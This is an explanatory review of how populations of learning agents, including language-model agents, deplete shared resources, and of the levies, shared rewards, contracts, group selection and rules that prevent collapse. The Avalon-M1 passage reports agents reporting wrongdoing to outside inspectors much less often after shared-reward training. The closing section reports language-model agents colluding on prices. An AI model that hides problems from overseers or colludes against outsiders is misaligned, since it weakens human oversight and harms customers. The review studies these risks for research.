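Each run must last long enough for the resource to respond. If every consumer raises its harvest intensity from 4.2 to 4.3, the total harvest immediately rises by 2.4%, but the resource and the consumers later die out. Recovery is slow near the fold, so runs there must last longer. The third run can also destroy the resource, so it should be done in a simulation or in a part of the environment that its operators are willing to lose.

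Opposite signs do not prove that extinction is near, since they also occur in the hawk-dove game, where no resource can run out. Baumann and Akçay (2026) describe another such conflict in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. In their model, people copy collaborators who earn more, so the use of generative AI spreads. This lowers the average payoff because the AI's quality declines as more people use it.

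The test can also miss a danger if it records only averages. A change that widens fluctuations could leave the average reward unchanged until one deep crash depletes the resource. Recording the lowest stock in each run as well as the average would help reveal this.

PBT runs already contain some of the necessary evidence. If a policy ranks near the top while it is rare, and total reward falls as its copies spread, the policy probably increases the reward of the agent using it but reduces the total. A control run is still needed because the agents keep learning as the copies spread, and that learning could be what lowers total reward.

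### What average reward hides

The same comparison can cover every mixture of behaviours, from no selfish agents to only selfish ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* describes such a test for language models. Its program combines a model's Collective and Selfish strategies in every proportion for groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, samples 200 groups for each mixture and records their total reward. If the reward falls gradually as the selfish share grows, there is time to respond, but if it falls steeply, the group could lose most of its reward with only a few more selfish agents.

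The equations for the study's common-pool game show what a steep decline looks like. The figures below are for large groups in which each player always cooperates or always defects, unlike the study's programs, which can react to other players.

| Share defecting | Reward per player, first round | Reward per player, all 20 rounds | Stock at the start of round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 40.0 | 100% |
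| 10% | 2.2 | 38.8 | 86% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 33.4 | 63% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 23.5 | 28% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

The first 10% of defectors reduce the total by only 3%, but 30% reduce it by 41%. A developer who tested only the first 10% would badly underestimate the later losses. Zhang and colleagues also found abrupt changes at intermediate shares in their communities of GPT-4o agents. They tested only five shares, with three runs at each, so they could locate the changes only roughly.

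Early rewards are misleading because they rise when the group uses up its stock. The more players defect, the higher the average reward in the first round. With 30% defecting, the average reward stays above the fully cooperative level for two rounds, while the stock falls to 69% by the start of the third. Gupta and colleagues account for this by measuring harvesting efficiency as the actual harvest divided by the largest sustainable one. A score above 1 in a given round means that the agents are taking too much, even though they are earning more.

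The makeup of a population can also change while its total size still looks healthy. Sanchez and Gore (2013) found in *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics* that cheaters barely changed the density at which yeast cultures settled, even though they made the cultures fragile in the dilution experiment described earlier. Tracking the share of cheaters would have given a warning that tracking total density would not.

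## Which changes to rewards, selection or rules prevent collapse?

Any change that makes taking extra resources unprofitable before the shared damage becomes fatal can prevent collapse. Levies, shared rewards, selection of whole groups and binding contracts have all worked in models or experiments. Most fail if agents can evade the rule or if none will give up some of their own reward to enforce it.

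Economists call this mechanism design. The designer picks an outcome, such as a resource that lasts, and then finds rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. In adaptive dynamics terms, the selection gradient has to reach zero while the population is still viable. Some traits in nature meet this condition because they harm their carriers, and the designer of an artificial population can add such harm deliberately.

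### A levy on harvesting

Parvinen and Dieckmann did not consider a levy on their consumers, but one can calculate its effect from their equations. Suppose each consumer pays k·s² out of its growth rate, where s is its harvest intensity, and all consumers share the proceeds equally. Residents pay k·s² and get k·s² back, so their equilibrium stays the same. A rare mutant pays k·s′² but also gets back only k·s², because the residents supply almost all of the refund. Its invasion fitness is

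r(s′; s) = 0.9N·(s′ − s) − k·(s′² − s²)

and the selection gradient is

g(s) = 0.9N − 2ks

To stop evolution at s = 3, where the resource density N is 0.672, the designer sets k = 0.9 × 0.672 / 6, or about 0.101. The gradient is then +0.36 at s = 2 and −0.42 at s = 4, so harvest intensity moves towards 3 from both sides. At s = 3, a mutant's growth rate is −0.101·(s′ − 3)², so mutants that harvest more or less than the residents decline. The resource stays at 0.67 and the consumers at 0.29, close to the largest number the resource can support.

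If the operator of the levy destroyed the proceeds instead of refunding them, the number of consumers at s = 3 would fall from 0.286 to 0.195. The resource would rise to 0.81, which would make harvesting more rewarding, so selection would raise s again until s stopped near 3.48, with consumers at 0.187. The refund must not depend on what each consumer paid, because a consumer that got its own payment back would have no reason to limit its harvesting.

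Setting k correctly requires an estimate of the resource. The next table shows what happens at other values, always with the refund.

| Levy k | Harvest intensity where evolution stops | Resource N | Consumers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | does not stop | 0 | 0 |
| 0.025 | does not stop | 0 | 0 |
| 0.034 | 4.27 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.050 | 3.98 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.101 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.303 | 1.38 | 0.93 | 0.18 |

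Setting the levy too low is more dangerous than setting it too high. A levy three times too high leaves food uneaten and reduces the number of consumers by 39%. A levy below 0.031 only slows evolution, and the population still crosses the extinction boundary at 4.283. At a levy of 0.034, the population stops just inside the boundary, where a modest shock could destroy it.

Evasion can make a correctly set levy too weak to prevent collapse. If consumers could hide half of their harvest intensity, they would pay a quarter of the intended amount, so a levy of 0.101 would work like one of 0.025 and the population would die out.

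In population-based training, the levy would have to reduce both the reward agents learn from and the score the program uses to rank them. If the program ranked agents by their harvest before the levy, copying would keep spreading the heaviest harvesters.

### One reward for the whole group

A levy reduces an agent's reward by part of the damage it does to others, whereas a shared reward includes all of that damage because every agent learns from the group's total. In Guo and colleagues' orchards, sharing the reward was enough to stop agents from picking the trees nearly bare.

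In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model with a shared reward. The model worked as an organisation in which a "CEO" could hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. After each task, the training program derived one number from the organisation's result and used it to reinforce or discourage everything that every agent had written, without trying to estimate each agent's contribution.

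The researchers then tested ten checkpoints, from step 50 to step 200, in situations the model had not trained on. In a shared fishery, the agents requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. This is limited evidence for shared rewards because the test gave the agents the quota, and the model was already this restrained at the earliest checkpoint, so training may not have caused the restraint.

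Other tests showed that the cooperation was narrow. When two teams could spend tokens on attacking each other, on themselves or on a pool that benefited all eight agents, the pool never got more than 1% of the tokens. Attacks fell from 56% of the tokens to about 2% before rising to between 10% and 12%, but the agents kept what they saved or gave it to their own team. In a stag hunt, the share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly argued that they could not rely on the others, but the reasoning did not become more selfish.

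Zarov and colleagues also checked whether agents would tell a human about wrongdoing:

- In one scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee. None did, but the share of runs in which any agent reported a concern to an inspector fell from 100% at step 50 to at most 7% from step 100 onwards.
- In another, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They refused, but the share of runs with a report fell from 77% to zero.
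- In the third, a company asked engineers to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every checkpoint. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, recovered to 68% and ended at 53%, with no significant change overall.

One possible reason is that training never rewarded agents for reporting outside the organisation, though the experiments cannot confirm this. A shared reward aligns agents with whatever it counts, and here it counted only the organisation's own results.

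### Selecting groups instead of individuals

Changing what agents learn from does not change which agents get copied. Animal breeders faced a similar selection problem long before AI researchers did. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop also peck and cannibalise the others, so breeding from them can lower the coop's total egg production.

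The geneticist William Muir housed hens in cages of nine, one family to a cage, and kept or rejected whole families according to how the cage performed. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. By then, the selected hens died no more often in crowded cages than unselected hens did when housed alone.

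Family groups were probably important to this success. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, tried the same approach with Japanese quail, housing some with relatives and others in random groups. Selection that took account of the group reduced deaths, but body weight rose ten times as fast in the family groups as in the random ones. In a random group, a bird's good behaviour mostly helps birds that do not carry its genes. Wang and colleagues' agents had to be grouped with similar agents for the same reason.

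A program can also mix the two kinds of selection by scoring each member as

score = (1 − w)·own result + w·group average

From the genetic measurements in their quail, Muir and colleagues calculated that w = 0.2 would give nearly the best possible improvement, whatever the composition of the groups. That value does not work for a resource that can run out. In the earlier example of policies that harvest in random groups of five, suppose all have reached s = 3.6. A policy that moves to 4.32 takes 2.18, and its group's average drops to 1.89. Policies in groups where everyone stays at 3.6 take 1.95. The greedier policy scores below them only if w is greater than 0.81.

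### Contracts between agents

Agents can also set up something like a levy themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one learning agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. If no agent vetoes it, the environment makes the transfers automatically.

The simplest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player therefore gets 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Under a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, a lone defector and its partner each get −1.5. Cooperating now earns −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator, and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. Both players gain by signing, since they can expect −1 with the contract and −2 without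 it.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If one agent proposes the contracts, the range of possible contracts is wide enough and every agent can observe the whole situation, then rational agents always reach the largest possible total reward. Gifts do not have this effect, because an agent decides whether to give after the others have acted, when it has no reason to do so.

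Contracts between agents were tested in Harvest and Cleanup with two, four and eight agents. In Harvest, the contract charged an agent for every apple it picked in a sparse patch and split the payment among the others. In Cleanup, agents paid whoever removed waste. Ordinary training did poorly with more agents because they had to judge contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. Training the agents first on randomly drawn contracts did at least as well as training a single controller to maximise total reward, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much room that they rarely competed.

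The theory also predicts two problems. The proposer can keep the whole gain by offering terms that leave everyone else no better off than without a contract. Letting several agents propose would be fairer, but it can make the outcome worse for the group, because one agent may steer the game into a position where the next proposer has to offer more for that agent's consent. In the experiments, the agents chose only the amount, and the experimenters wrote the other terms of the contracts.

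Language models can also write the terms of a contract. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares, with each model holding tokens that the other needed. Without a contract, a player could promise tokens for its partner's next move and then withhold them. With a contract, the program transferred the tokens, and a player that didn't have enough scored zero. The models achieved better joint results with contracts than with ordinary trading.

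### What selection does once the rules have changed

Selection on individual success can increase cooperation if the rules make cooperation pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested this with six language models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They told every model to maximise its own points and compared several rules:

- Repetition lets the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
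- Reputation changes the partners every round but shows what they did before.
- A mediator plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, according to a plan that all can read in advance.
- A contract makes players pay one another for certain actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a version and the players voted on which to use. The researchers then simulated 1,000 steps of selection in which models with higher payoffs became more common. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

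| Rule | Average payoff with all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed the last cooperative models when there was no rule. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it instead removed models that defected by mistake or failed to identify cooperation as the more rewarding choice. Selection was equally strong in both cases, but the rules made it favour cooperation, as the levy does above s = 3.

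These results do not cover every way that long-term selection could go wrong. The simulation only changed how common six existing models were, so no mutant could arise and find a loophole in a contract. None of the games included a resource that could run out. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that universal defection, with every contract rejected, remains stable under all of these rules. The best rule may depend on the setting. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways of committing agents in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding, and found that their effectiveness varied across these settings.

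### Who pays for enforcement?

When contracts can't be enforced automatically, agents have to discipline one another. In Zarov and colleagues' public goods game, agents that could punish one another contributed between 94% and 97% of what they had. Without punishment, contributions reached 81% at one checkpoint and fell to 31% at a later one.

Punishment does not always help. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let language models of several sizes pay to reduce another player's earnings, an option that raises cooperation among people. It did not raise cooperation among models of any size. The models punished higher contributors more, which penalised the behaviour that punishment was meant to protect. The benefits of punishment can also disappear quickly when it stops. In a simulation of rule-based harvesters by Gupta and colleagues, cooperation declined and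 the stock shrank faster soon after the researchers switched punishment off.

The main objection to sanctions is that enforcement is itself a public good. Everyone benefits when someone punishes an overharvester, but only the punisher gives up reward to do it, a problem that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls a second-order dilemma. Suppose a punisher gives up 1 point to take 3 from an overharvester. An agent that harvests just as modestly but leaves the punishing to others finishes 1 point ahead of the punisher. A program that copies the highest scorers will therefore remove the punishers first, and the overharvesters can return once few punishers are left.

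One response is to punish those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such rules metanorms, and *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) discusses them as a way to stop free-riding. But this extra punishment also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so agents still have a reason to leave it to others.

Reputation is an easier sanction to apply, since an agent loses nothing by refusing to help a known cheat and may even save effort. But observers must tell a cheat from an agent that justly refused to help one. In theory, information about partners' earlier partners solves this problem, but in the experiments of Tewolde's group, it made cooperation less common. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record.

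The most convincing reply is to take enforcement away from the agents. Under the levy and the automatic contracts, no agent can gain an advantage by not enforcing the rules. An operator still has to pay for monitoring, but selection among the agents cannot remove the operator. Both methods still depend on knowing who did what. The proof for contracts assumes that the agents' actions are visible, or at least that the state of the world reveals who broke the agreement, and even an automatic levy fails when consumers hide half of their harvest.

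### Laws that agents write themselves

Agents might know better than a designer which rules their situation needs. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tested this in September 2026 in a version of the GovSim fishery. Each of the five agents needs 7 units per round to stay in the game. After every harvest, the agents discuss the situation and can propose laws written as short programs. The environment tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority runs automatically from then on.

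The study used eight language models, with five runs for each model in each condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the agents expelled members.

| Sustainable catch (the five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is promising but uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons. Catch limits were the most common proposal, at 47% of the total, and about a third passed.

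In the last row, no limit on catches could have succeeded, because the lake yields 28 and the five agents together need 35. The group needed either fewer members or food from elsewhere. A treasury of 100 units raised success to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed to the end in ten of these 40 runs. Letting the models reason at length also raised success to 27.5%, but every one of those groups had expelled a member. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised success to 15%, which was not a significant gain.

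Votes depended more on how the ballot described a law than on what the law did. In repeated votes, the same expulsion law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent who would leave at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come in a later round and the preview showed no victim. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. A group that writes its own rules may therefore accept or reject a rule that could prevent collapse because of how it is presented.

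### Taking turns by a common signal

Some overharvesting happens because agents cannot coordinate, and in those cases changing the rewards may be unnecessary. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained up to 64 agents in a simulated fishery. Each agent learned separately and saw only its own past efforts and earnings. The researchers then showed all the agents the same repeating sequence of numbers, which was unrelated to the fish.

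Their equations show how this can help. With two boats, an unharvested stock of 1 and a growth parameter of 1, a boat at full effort catches half the fish present. If both boats fish at full effort, they catch everything and the fishery collapses. If one fishes when the signal is odd and the other when it is even, half the stock survives each season. The stock then settles at 0.61, and the boats take turns catching 0.31 indefinitely.

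Danassis and colleagues gave agents in a fishery experiment a signal, without changing the rewards or the learning method. The agents learned to harvest in turns, or to leave the fishery alone at certain values of the signal. On average, their total earnings rose by 258%, and the range of conditions under which the stock lasted widened by 46%.

The signal doesn't change the rewards, so it doesn't stop an agent from fishing out of turn. In the two-boat example, a boat that goes out at full effort in its partner's season catches 0.31 immediately and nothing afterward. This benefits the boat only if its discount factor is below 0.62. Fishing a little in the partner's season does less damage, and doing it once benefits the boat at any discount factor below about 0.89. A signal therefore suits patient agents that lack coordination, but it offers little protection when selection favors the largest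 immediate catch.

### Limits on harvesting and on copying

The most direct rule is a limit on how much each agent may take. In the consumer-resource model, preventing mutants from exceeding s = 3 would stop evolution at that value as reliably as the levy. But a fixed limit can become dangerous when conditions change. In the GovSim fishery, five agents limited to 10 fish each would harvest sustainably while the lake could hold 100. After its capacity fell to 56, the same limit would let them take 50 of the 56 fish, and the stock would recover only to 12.

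Suggesting how much to harvest is a poor substitute for limiting it. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) had people harvest a common resource, with a preset amount that they could change. A low preset amount reduced harvesting at first, but this effect wore off faster than the effect of a high one.

A limit can also adapt to what people do. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a game where a planner hands out resources and players decide how much to return to the common fund. They trained networks to imitate human players, used reinforcement learning to develop an allocation rule on these imitations, and found that the rule also encouraged real people to keep contributing. The planner controls access to the resource, whereas a levy or fine would apply after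 the harvest.

Slowing selection is another option. Gupta and colleagues tested groups of language-model agents that could vote on a shared norm, learn from peers they could see were doing well, or do both. Groups that started out selfish and could only vote lasted 38 rounds on average, in some cases longer than groups that could do both. Groups that could only learn from successful peers lasted about 18 rounds, averaged over all starting attitudes. Imitation seems to have spread the habits of agents that were temporarily ahead.

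Slower copying delays collapse but does not prevent it. In the consumer-resource model without a levy, halving the rate at which mutants appear would roughly double the time to extinction. The delay is useful if somebody watches for the warning signs and changes the rules in time.

### Cooperation at the expense of others

All these remedies help agents cooperate, which can also help them exploit everyone else. Fishing crews that agree to land fewer fish may save the stock, but sellers that agree to offer fewer goods raise prices for their customers. In both cases, each member gives up an immediate gain so that the group earns more, so a contract that supports one agreement could support the other. Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a risk of their work.

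Earlier studies cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that language-model agents in simulated markets can divide the market or settle on collusive prices without being told to. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* mentions similar behaviour in simulated financial societies.

If agents can collude without contracts or mediators, withholding these tools will not prevent collusion. Written contracts might even make collusion easier to detect, because an operator can read them, and the operator can then refuse to enforce some of their terms. An operator can check a levy or a published mediator in the same way, but has less to inspect when agents rely on private understandings.

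A better safeguard is to include outsiders in the total that a designer tries to raise. If the sellers' customers are included, the price agreement lowers the total, while the fishing agreement can still raise it. A shared reward or group score that covers only the agents cannot distinguish between the two agreements. The fall in reporting under Avalon-M1's shared reward suggests that outside oversight also needs some support in training, and Zarov and colleagues plan to test rewards for agents that report problems to people outside their organisation.
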